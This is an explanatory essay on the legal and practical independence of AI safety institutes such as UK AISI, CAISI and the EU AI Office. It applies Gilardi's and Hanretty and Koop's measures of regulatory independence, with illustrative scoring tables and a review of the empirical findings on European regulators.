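# Legal and practical independence of AI safety institutes and regulators

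## What does it mean for an AI safety body to be independent?

AI safety institutes are state bodies that test and study advanced AI systems. In 2026 the British and American institutes were both part of government departments and not legally separate from them, but their influence differed greatly. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted the British institute's warning to a committee of MPs and announced a cabinet committee on AI. At the time, the American institute had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

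The British body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV's site, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burnham quoted a statement that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

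People call both the British institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, "independent", but they mean different things by it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, refers to evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", which concerns companies and not ministers. An Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, calls CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The same sentence reports that, according to two former officials, CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

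### Institutes and regulators

The founding paper gives UK AISI the jobs of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between government, companies, academics and other states. In an evaluation, testers check whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon, whether its safeguards hold against a determined attacker, and whether it can deceive its operators or copy itself. According to the paper, the institute is "not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for release decisions. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute also has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could give it that power.

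A regulator is a public body with legal powers to make or enforce rules on companies. America's car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crash-tests cars, publishes the data, and sets national safety standards. An AI safety institute similarly tests AI models and may publish the results, but it has no power to make or enforce rules. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, is a regulator.

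### Four properties that come apart

Formal (or legal) independence is protection from political interference that is written into the law or instrument setting up a body. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) measures it with questions that can be answered from a statute: how long the head serves, who appoints and who can dismiss that person, where the money comes from, and who can overturn a decision. A familiar form is removal protection, which allows the head to be dismissed only for stated causes such as misconduct. No such rule prevented the American government from hiring a director for CAISI in April 2026 and firing that director within days.

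Practical (or de facto) independence is the degree to which a body reaches and states its conclusions without interference, whatever its founding law says. It can be greater or less than the body's formal independence. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) presents measurements in which Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority had more independence in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal protections but little independence in practice.

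Standing is how much weight government, companies and the public give to what a body says. Legal powers are what it can compel others to do, such as hand over a model, answer questions, delay a release or pay a fine. Gilardi's index counts powers as part of formal independence, with regulatory competencies making up a fifth of the score. This works well enough for utilities regulators, but for AI bodies it obscures the difference between powers and independence. A regulator has powers without independence if a minister can cancel its fines, while an institute whose head nobody can dismiss is independent but lacks power if it cannot obtain a model.

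Suppose a parliament creates an AI commissioner with a seven-year term that no minister can cut short. The commissioner cannot demand documents, staff on loan from the ministry soften every draft before release, and nobody reads the result. This commissioner has only formal independence. UK AISI is close to the reverse case, since it has no statutory protection and no powers, but the prime minister quotes it.

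Independence does not guarantee that a regulator will do its job well or keep its reputation. Gilardi and Maggetti describe Britain's former Financial Services Authority as independent both formally and in fact, with more than 2,500 staff and important regulatory powers. Critics still blamed it for a "light-touch" approach and for failing to prevent the financial crisis, and by 2010 the government planned to break it up.

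### Independent of whom?

The most obvious party for an AI safety body to be independent of is its own government, which pays its staff and chooses its leaders. UK AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology on the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives her second post as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Gilardi's index gives a regulator a lower score for independence if its head or board members may hold other government offices.

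People disagree about whether such closeness harms a body. Critics of the White House arrangement told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right, because a body can gain standing while losing practical independence.

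Independence also concerns the body's relationship with the companies whose systems it tests. Gilardi and Maggetti treat this as a separate relationship with its own warning signs: staff who move between regulator and industry, frequent contacts, and a budget too small for the work. The extreme case is capture, in which a body comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to oversee. Gilardi and Maggetti argue that an agency cannot serve both politicians and industry, so one with little independence from politicians should have a good deal of independence from industry.

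This probably does not carry over to AI safety institutes, because the argument is based on sixteen European regulators, and regulators have powers of their own. An institute without powers can depend on ministers for money and, at the same time, on companies for access to models. UK AISI sees models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they pick. "Entirely" is too strong, since a state institute also runs tests, but that institute still needs the companies' permission.

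A safety body can work with industry without being captured by it. CAISI worked with the company Scale AI on a 600-question test of how models handle chemistry that could be used for good or harm, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes. Companies often have this kind of specialist knowledge, and a government tester that refused to work with them at all would know less.

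The older literature leaves out foreign governments. Gilardi and Maggetti's measures of practical independence cover politicians and regulated firms but not other states, presumably because a national regulator can usually reach the firms in its own market. UK AISI's position is different, since the most advanced models come largely from American companies. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked those companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express, although the institute had written that Anthropic was not giving its Mythos 5.1 model to any organisation outside the United States. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said afterwards that a country relying on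 someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A British statute on who may dismiss the institute's director would not have affected that request. A legal power to demand models from any company selling in Britain might have, though a company facing conflicting demands from two governments could decide to stop selling there.

### Why governments tie their own hands

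It is odd for a government to insulate a public body from its control, because the usual advice on delegation is to keep control over whoever receives the task, in case they pursue their own ends. Wanting expertise explains why ministers delegate to specialists, but not why they would give up control over them. Gilardi gives two reasons why they might.

One reason to make an agency independent is credibility. In an example from the economists Kydland and Prescott, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People suspect that it will relent once there are families to protect, so they build. The government does relent, and the country ends up with both the houses and the defences. The promise failed because everyone could see that the government would later prefer to break it. Investors reason the same way about a state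 that promises friendly rules before they build a power network and may raise taxes afterwards. Handing the decision to an agency that ministers do not directly control makes the promise easier to believe.

The logic extends fairly easily to AI testing. Suppose a government announces that its testers will publish whatever they find. A year later, they find something alarming in a model from a company that has just agreed to build data centres in the country, and ministers are tempted to keep it quiet. Companies and the public can foresee this, so they will doubt the promise from the start unless ministers have no control over publication.

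Gilardi argues, however, that governments face the most pressure to be credible where they want private investment, and less where they want to protect people from harm. Consistent with this, his data show that regulators of telecoms and electricity have on average about twice the formal independence of those for medicines, food safety and the environment. An AI safety body belongs with the second group, so his theory implies that governments would feel little need to make it independent. They may still have other motives for doing so, such as shifting blame for failures onto somebody else.

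Gilardi's second reason is political uncertainty. A government that expects to lose office may want its policy to outlast it, and an agency beyond ministers' control is harder for the next government to redirect. Gilardi quotes an account of the liberalisation of British telecoms which says that Conservative leaders under Margaret Thatcher favoured independent regulators partly so that Labour could not easily capture them. But the government also binds itself. A party that expects to return to power soon would bind itself for longer than it binds its rivals, so the parties most eager to insulate agencies tend to be those with poor prospects of returning.

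The same objection applies to both reasons. If a government can easily withdraw the powers it delegates, the delegation is not credible and will not outlast that government. Some scholars, mainly of central banks, conclude that independence works only where a political system has many veto players, meaning actors who must agree to any change of policy. Scholars of regulation tend to think that veto players serve the same purpose as independence and make it less necessary. Gilardi's analysis of 106 regulators in seventeen countries favours the second view, since countries with more veto players wrote less independence into law. But this finding concerns what governments enact, and does not show that the legal protection held when a later government put pressure on a regulator.

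The objection applies strongly to a body that ministers can reorganise without a vote in parliament. Even so, a policy can survive without legal protection if the next government supports it, so the protection matters when the next government wants to get rid of the body. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up UK AISI in 2023, and three years later a Labour prime minister was asking for its advice.

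### From access to action

"Heeded" needs a definition as much as "independent" does, because being heeded involves five steps, and a body can succeed at one and fail at the next.

1. *The body gets access.* Testers need the model, and often documents and the company's own results. Legal powers matter most here. Where there are none, standing with the companies has to do the work, and independence from foreign governments matters too.
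2. *It reaches a candid finding.* This is where practical independence counts, from ministers and companies alike. Formal independence could help by protecting the jobs and the budget of the people who write the finding down.
3. *It can make the finding known.* A statutory right to publish would count as formal independence of a very useful sort. UK AISI's letter came out at Burnham's request, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), and a less willing prime minister could presumably have kept it in a drawer.
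4. *It receives an answer.* Someone with authority accepts the finding or rejects it, ideally with reasons. Standing can bring this about informally. A law can also require a reply, which places a duty on the recipient and leaves the body's own independence as it was.
5. *Action follows.* A company delays or changes a model, or a government spends money or makes a rule. Legal powers can force this; otherwise it turns on standing and on what else is pressing on the people who decide.

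If this is right, protecting a director from dismissal should mainly affect the second and third steps. It is unlikely, on its own, to make a company hold back a product.

The fifth step is also the hardest to observe, because action can follow a finding without resulting from it. Burnham's change of tone followed both the institute's letter and a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, and one commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought that both had been necessary. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic's chief executive said that the company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. He had spoken to Burnham two days before, but the Associated Press report does not link the conversation to the delay.

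## How much legal independence do AI safety bodies have?

UK AISI and CAISI have almost no legal independence, since their governments can replace their leaders and reorganise them without passing a law. On an index from 0 to 1, UK AISI scores about 0.11 and CAISI about 0.06, even when scored generously. The regulators in Gilardi's European data average 0.41.

### Gilardi's index

Gilardi's index consists of 21 questions about what a regulator's statute says, grouped into five blocks. Each answer gets a score from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). The total score is the average of the five block averages, so each block counts for a fifth of it.

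The block on the agency head has six questions. A term of more than eight years scores 1.00, a five-year term 0.60, and no fixed term 0.00. Appointment by one or two ministers scores 0.00, by parliament 0.50, and by the agency's own board 1.00. A law that rules out dismissal scores 1.00, one that allows it only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67, and one that leaves it to the appointer's discretion scores 0.00. The other three questions are whether the head may hold another government office, whether the appointment is renewable, and whether the law requires the head to be independent. The block on the management board repeats these questions for its members.

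Four questions cover the agency's relations with government and parliament. The first is whether the law states that the agency is independent. The next two cover the agency's formal obligations to government and to parliament. For each, no obligation scores 1.00, an annual report for information scores 0.67, and full accountability scores 0.00. The last question is who, other than a court, can overturn the agency's decisions.

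The block on finance and organisation covers where an agency's money comes from and who controls its budget, internal structure and staffing. Fees from the regulated industry score 1.00 and government money scores 0.00. The block on competences has a single question, which is whether the agency regulates alone (1.00), shares the job with the government (0.25) or only gives advice (0.00).

The blocks have equal weight but contain different numbers of questions, so the weights of individual questions vary widely. The competences question is worth 0.20 of the total, each finance question 0.05, and each question about the head 0.033. Adding removal protection for a head whom a minister can dismiss at any time raises a body's score by about 0.02. Giving the body sole power to regulate, while leaving the minister free to dismiss its head, raises the score by 0.20, about nine times as much.

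### Are the weights right?

Hanretty and Koop object to this kind of scoring in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*. Gilardi defends equal weights on the grounds that nobody knows how much each block contributes. Hanretty and Koop reply that grouping the questions makes the weights arbitrary again, because somebody has to decide which questions go into which block, and blocks differ in size.

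They also object to counting a regulator's powers as independence. If regulators that score high on an index combining the two get better results, researchers cannot tell whether independence or power is the cause.

Hanretty and Koop also object to how Gilardi's index scores laws that are silent on a question. If a law does not mention whether a board member may hold another government post, it gets the same score as a law that allows it. Hanretty and Koop point out that the drafters may have assumed no minister would take the job. They make the same objection about dismissal, but it fits less well there because Gilardi's published index gives a silent law 0.33 and a law that leaves dismissal to open discretion 0.00.

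They instead estimate the weights from data. They surveyed 502 regulators worldwide in the seven sectors Gilardi had studied and received answers about 175. To check the answers, they read the statutes of twenty European competition authorities and found that the two agreed well.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. An exam question is useful if strong students get it right more often than weak ones. If both groups do equally well, the question is measuring something else. Hanretty and Koop treat each agency as a student, each legal provision as an exam question, and formal independence as the ability that nobody can observe directly:

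x\*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the independence of agency *i*, and βⱼ is how closely question *j* tracks independence. The term αⱼ adjusts for how hard it is to score well on the question, and εᵢⱼ is random error. The more thresholds x\* passes, the higher the category of the agency's answer. The model also estimates the thresholds from the data, so the step from a four-year term to a five-year one can count for more or less than the step from five years to six.

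Hanretty and Koop dropped four questions because their β values were negative or close to zero: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what obligations the agency has to parliament, and whether it has sole competence. Of the remaining questions, the one about the length of board members' terms was the most informative. The hardest concessions for politicians to make were full control over internal organisation and terms of more than six years for the head, while giving an audit office control of the budget was fairly easy.

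The new measure changes some conclusions. When Hanretty and Koop used it to rescore Gilardi's data, formal independence no longer fell where governments change very often. The original data had seemed to show that fall, which Gilardi's argument about political uncertainty predicts.

Hanretty and Koop's case against counting powers is convincing because it doesn't depend on the statistics, but their case against the appointment questions is weaker. The model shows which provisions tend to appear together in statutes, and a provision can protect an agency even if it doesn't tend to appear with the others. They also acknowledge that the method of appointment may affect independence in practice. The survey is biased towards richer countries, whose agencies were more likely to reply.

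Both versions of the index rely on an agency having a statute. Hanretty and Koop define an independent regulatory agency as a body that regulates, has some public authority and is not subordinate to elected politicians. UK AISI and CAISI fall outside this definition because they don't regulate and are subordinate to elected politicians.

### The British institute's legal position

UK AISI's founding document is a policy paper that Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, presented to Parliament in November 2023. It was a command paper, which ministers can use to tell Parliament about a policy without asking it to pass a law. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced that April. In the paper, the government called the institute "a new institution established for the long-term", but gave it no legal protection that would make the decision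 to establish it hard to reverse.

The paper sets no rules for appointing or dismissing the institute's head. It states only that Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, will chair the institute, and that the search for a chief executive will begin shortly. The external advisory board has no stated authority over the institute. Hogarth was still the chair in July 2026, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. By November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. When Jade Leung became vice-chair in September, the Cabinet Office announced her appointment with statements from the prime minister and the AI minister. The announcement gives no length of term or grounds for removal.

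The government also controls the institute's funding. In 2023 it promised to fund the institute each year at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed that much. This is more than many government teams receive, but ministers made the promise and would judge whether the institute had met the condition.

Ministers can also move the institute between departments, as they did in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the prime minister was breaking up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had founded UK AISI, and transferring the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In October, the AI Security Institute's home page still described it as a directorate of the old department. The move brought the institute closer to the prime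 minister but did not change its legal protection.

The same founding paper gave the institute no legal powers. AI companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government wrote that it would "seek" the same for the institute. In October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". At the end of November the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

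### The American centre's legal position

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It appears to have no statute of its own either. The department set it up under President Biden, when leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

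The centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. One director lasted only days in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Raman would take over. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and that the head of its parent institute was also its acting director. A law barring the director from holding another government post would have prevented this arrangement.

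Control over the centre has also shifted within the government, reportedly at the invitation of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. In about April 2026 he invited two White House officials, science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men.

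Congress votes the money for federal agencies, so the administration has less control over the total than British ministers do. This makes no difference on Gilardi's index, because the money comes from the government in both countries.

### Scoring the bodies

The table below gives answers to Gilardi's questions, worked out by hand as an illustration rather than taken from a published measurement. Where an answer is open to dispute, the table uses the one more generous to the institute.

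For contrast, the last column shows scores for a hypothetical regulator with a fairly conventional statute. A minister appoints its head and board members for five years, renewable once, and can dismiss them only for misconduct. The head and board members may not hold other government posts. The regulator is funded by industry fees, manages its own organisation with oversight from an audit office, and reports annually to government and parliament. It is the only regulator in its sector, though a specialised appeals body can overturn its decisions.

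| Question | UK AISI | CAISI | Invented regulator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Head: length of term | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Head: who appoints | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Head: dismissal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Head: other government posts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Head: renewable appointment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Head: legal requirement of independence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| *Average for the head* | *0.06* | *0.06* | *0.46* |
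| *Average for the board (same six questions)* | *0.00* | *0.00* | *0.46* |
| Relations: independence stated in law | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Relations: obligations to government | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Relations: obligations to parliament | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Relations: who can overturn decisions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| *Average for relations* | *0.25* | *0.25* | *0.75* |
| Finance: source of budget | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
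| Finance: control of budget | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Organisation: internal structure | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Organisation: staff | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| *Average for finance and organisation* | *0.25* | *0.00* | *0.92* |
| *Competences* | *0.00* | *0.00* | *1.00* |
| Sum of the five blocks | 0.56 | 0.31 | 3.59 |
| Score (sum divided by five) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.72 |

The invented regulator is realistic, since Gilardi gives Sweden's medicines regulator 0.69 and Spain's electricity regulator 0.44. The highest score among his 106 cases is 0.83. His average of 0.41 includes 23 cases that score 0 because a ministry regulated directly, without a separate authority. Without them the average would be about 0.52. The British institute is also unusual for its own country, because British regulators, like Irish, French and Swedish ones, score relatively well in his data.

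Nearly all the points that the two institutes earn are debatable. Both get 0.33 for dismissal because their founding arrangements seem to contain no rule about it, but the American dismissal in April suggests that 0.00 would be more accurate. The lack of a rule usually favours the government when an office is inside a department, though Hanretty and Koop have good reason to doubt that it always does for a regulator with a detailed statute.

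The full mark for relations with parliament is even odder. An agency scores 1.00 if it has no formal obligations to parliament, and neither institute appears to have any of its own, because the minister or secretary above it answers to the legislature instead. The institutes therefore get their best score because they are subordinate. Hanretty and Koop's data also suggest that having no such obligations is a poor sign of independence, since agencies with heavier reporting duties to the legislature tended to have more formal independence overall.

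UK AISI gets half marks for structure and staff because its website describes "a unique structure within the government" that lets it work like a start-up. This is the institute's own description and may reflect habit more than any rule. CAISI, the American centre, gets no marks for either because of the plan to move its senior staff, but that plan is evidence about practice rather than legal independence. Scoring CAISI as generously as UK AISI would raise it to the same score, 0.11.

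The scores also depend slightly on how one treats the missing boards. Leaving out the block on boards, instead of entering a zero for it, would give UK AISI 0.14 and CAISI 0.08. A stricter scorer could apply Gilardi's rule for work that a ministry does itself and give both 0.

The next table adds the EU AI Office. Its generous figure treats the European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models as belonging to the Office alone, and assumes zero elsewhere. The last column removes the four questions that Hanretty and Koop rejected and averages the rest. This only approximates their correction, because their full model estimates a weight for each remaining question.

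| Body | Strict score | Generous score | Generous score without the four rejected questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UK AISI | 0 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| CAISI | 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Invented regulator | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The EU AI Office ranks first among the three AI bodies if the score counts powers as independence and last if it doesn't, so the order of the three means very little. All three score far below a regulator with a conventional statute on every version of the score. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and any that sits inside a ministry on the same terms would presumably score about as low.

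### What the scores leave out

An index based on statutes does not measure informal pressure. When the White House asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally, the centre's score stayed the same because no law or written rule had changed. A body with a low score can also be more independent in practice than its score suggests. In July 2026, while the government was reorganising his institute, Hogarth warned publicly that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. He spoke out despite having no legal protection, though one remark is weak evidence of practical independence.

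The index does not measure expertise either. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has attracted them despite paying less than the private sector, and that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. A regulator could score 0.83 on the index without employing anyone able to find such vulnerabilities. The index also does not account for the risk that staff who came from AI companies expect to go back to them.

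The index is most misleading about dependence on companies. Gilardi gives the top score of 1.00 on the funding question to a regulator funded by industry fees, because ministers cannot then threaten its budget. This makes sense if the law makes the fees compulsory and hundreds of firms pay them. But if a few AI companies funded their own tester and could stop paying, it would still score 1.00 despite depending heavily on them.

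UK AISI scores 0.00 there because its money comes from the government, but it relies on companies for the models it tests. Narayan confirmed in October 2026 that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but according to The Indian Express, his announcement did not name every model under evaluation. The founding paper also included plans for companies to lend staff to the institute, which has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Hanretty and Koop state that they measure only independence from politicians, so neither index would change if a developer withdrew its models. A fuller measure for AI testers would have to include whether a company can end access at will and whether it has any say over what the testers publish.

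## Does legal independence make a regulator independent in practice?

Legal independence probably makes a regulator somewhat more independent in practice, but the effect looks small, and some researchers have not found it. The best evidence comes from western European regulators of telecoms, finance, energy and similar sectors. Some of them act independently even though the law gives them little protection from politicians, while others still give way to politicians despite strong legal protection.

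This question is hard to answer partly because interference is hard to observe. A minister's phone call to a regulator leaves no public record, and a regulator who already knows what the minister wants can comply without being asked. Researchers therefore look for outward signs, such as how often an agency's chief leaves after an election, and much of their disagreement comes from choosing different signs.

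### Maggetti's sixteen regulators

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 regulators from several western European countries and sectors. His measures of independence from politicians, listed by Gilardi and Maggetti, include how often people move between the agency and politics, how often the two sides are in contact, how much say politicians have over the agency's budget and internal organisation, whether appointments are partisan, and how much outsiders influence the regulation itself. He used similar measures for independence from the companies each agency regulates.

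If the law settled the matter, agencies with stronger statutes would score higher in practice. They do, but only slightly. The line that Gilardi and Maggetti fit to the 16 agencies is:

practical independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × legal independence

An agency with a legal score of 0.4 would have a practical score of about 0.47, and one with a legal score of 0.7 about 0.58. Legal scores account for only 5% of the variation in practical scores between agencies. The slope is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, so the true slope could easily be zero. It could also be fairly large, because 16 cases are too few to detect anything but a very strong effect.

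Maggetti mainly used a different method, fuzzy-set analysis, which is used to test whether one condition is necessary or sufficient for another. Each agency gets a score from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs to the set of legally independent agencies, and another for how far it belongs to the set of agencies that are independent in practice. A score of 1 means the agency is fully in the set, 0 means it is fully outside, and 0.5 means it is no more in than out.

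If legal independence is sufficient, every agency should have at least as much independence in practice as it has in law. If it is necessary, no agency should have more in practice than in law. Real agencies rarely fit either pattern perfectly, so researchers calculate how closely they come to it. With *x* for an agency's legal score and *y* for its practical score, the standard formulas are:

consistency with sufficiency = Σ min(*x*, *y*) ÷ Σ *x*

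consistency with necessity = Σ min(*x*, *y*) ÷ Σ *y*

The expression min(*x*, *y*) means the smaller of an agency's two scores, and Σ means the sum over all the agencies. Here are three invented ones:

| Agency | Legal (*x*) | Practical (*y*) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ports regulator | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Seeds regulator | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Radio regulator | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
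| Sum | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Consistency with sufficiency is 1.1 ÷ 1.8 = 0.61, and consistency with necessity is 1.1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.73. Researchers usually look for about 0.8 for sufficiency and 0.9 for necessity, so legal independence fails both tests here.

The ports regulator lowers consistency with sufficiency the most, because it has a strong statute but little independence in practice. Without it, consistency with sufficiency rises to 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89. The seeds regulator rules out necessity, because it is largely independent in practice with hardly any legal protection. Leaving out only that agency raises consistency with necessity to 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1.

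A condition that fails both tests on its own can still matter in combination with another. Suppose the three agencies score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for working in a country with many veto players. An agency's score for having both a strong statute and many veto players is the smaller of its two scores, which gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7. The formula for sufficiency now gives (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6) ÷ (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.91. In this example, a strong statute is enough only where many actors could block an attack on the agency.

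Maggetti found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice among the 16 agencies he studied. For example, Sweden's financial regulator resembles the invented ports regulator, and Sweden's competition authority resembles the seeds regulator. As in the invented example, the law still mattered in combination with other factors. Gilardi and Maggetti report that agencies tended to be independent of politicians if they were old, or if they had strong legal protection in a country with several veto players. The agencies most independent in practice were also heavily involved in European networks of regulators, which gave them expertise and allies.

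These results depend on several judgements. For example, whoever scores the agencies has to decide how frequent contact with ministers must be before an agency counts as more dependent than independent, and changing that threshold changes the scores. With so few agencies, one or two changed scores can affect the results.

### What happened to the central bankers

Research on central banks suggested that the turnover of governors is a simpler sign of practical independence. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared central banks' legal independence with how often their governors changed. In industrial countries, greater legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, and turnover was a better guide. A law might give governors long terms, but that is little evidence of independence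 if no governor ever completes one.

A government may also sack a governor because prices have risen, so the comparison does not show that removing governors causes inflation. The benefit of legal independence is not settled even for rich countries. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) reports that inflation tends to be lower where central banks have more legal independence, but that the size of the effect depends on which countries and years a researcher includes.

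### Which chiefs keep their jobs

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, applied the central-bank approach to regulators. They collected the dates of service of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in seventeen western European countries and calculated each agency's vulnerability and turnover. Vulnerability is the percentage of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of chief executive. Turnover is one divided by the average number of years that chief executives stayed.

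They put both figures on a common scale, by subtracting the average for all agencies and dividing by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely the agencies are spread. They then combined them:

practical independence = 1 − (scaled turnover + scaled vulnerability) ÷ 2

Suppose an agency's chiefs last four years on average, and a quarter of changes of government bring a new chief. Its turnover and vulnerability are then both 0.25. Average turnover is 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the agency's scaled turnover is (0.25 − 0.19) / 0.12 = 0.5. Average vulnerability is 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so its scaled vulnerability is (0.25 − 0.09) / 0.14 ≈ 1.14. The mean of the two scaled values is 0.82, so the agency's practical independence is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, well below the average of 1.

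Hanretty and Koop compared these scores with the agencies' statutes, allowing for other differences between countries. Agencies with more legal independence were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in legal independence raised practical independence by about 0.2. The same increase in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised it by roughly 0.5 on the figures they report, by far the largest effect. Agencies in countries with more veto players were also more independent.

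A statute alone can do little to make a regulator independent in practice. Greece's financial regulator scores almost 2.25 points lower than Germany's on practical independence, and moving from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest would add only about 1 point. Hanretty and Koop calculate that the Greek regulator would overtake the German one only if it had the third-strongest statute in the sample and Greece became as law-abiding as Norway. They still recommend better statutes, because a parliament can enact those directly, unlike the rule of law.

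The finding is less secure than it looks because it depends on controlling for the right factors. The plain correlation between legal and practical independence in the data is only 0.03, and the effect appears only after controlling for the rule of law and veto players. Doing so is legitimate and has a plausible rationale. Germany and Austria tend to give their regulators weak statutes, while Italian and Irish regulators have strong ones, so a simple comparison of agencies mixes up the effect of statutes with other differences between those countries.

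The finding also depends on counting departures within six months of a change of government. When Hanretty and Koop extended the window to nine or twelve months, the results looked similar, but the effect of legal independence was no longer statistically significant, even at the loosest conventional threshold. It did not lose significance in this way when they replaced their measure of legal independence with Gilardi's original index.

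Job security is also an uncertain sign of independence. A chief may keep a post for years because ministers leave the agency alone, or because the chief does whatever ministers want. Hanretty and Koop checked this by looking at the 26 chiefs who had served for twelve years or more. Eighteen worked at agencies where no chief had been replaced soon after a change of government. The biographies of the others did not suggest obedience either. Valfrid Paulsson, who headed Sweden's environmental regulator, successfully opposed his own government's plan to dam a river. The check covers only the longest-serving chiefs, so it is weaker evidence about chiefs who keep quiet for six years and leave on good terms.

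The measure can also miss interference. About three years after its election in 1997, Britain's Labour government chose not to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, the competition regulator. Some observers told the Financial Times that the real reason was his refusal to open politically inspired inquiries. If they were right, this was clear political pressure, but it came too late to count as a departure within six months and would only slightly raise measured turnover.

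Turnover is also an imperfect measure because a law that gives chiefs longer terms may keep them in post without making them any bolder. Hanretty and Koop reply that only a few of their questions about legal independence concern appointing and dismissing chiefs, and that many chiefs leave before their terms end. Five of the 22 questions they list concern the chief's term, reappointment or dismissal. This overlap is probably too small to explain the whole result, but it may explain some of it.

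### Protected posts for political friends

Ministers can influence an agency through their choice of leaders, without dismissing anyone. Ennser-Jedenastik studied about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He searched biographies, official documents and press archives for links to a governing party, such as having been a member, stood for election for it or worked for its politicians.

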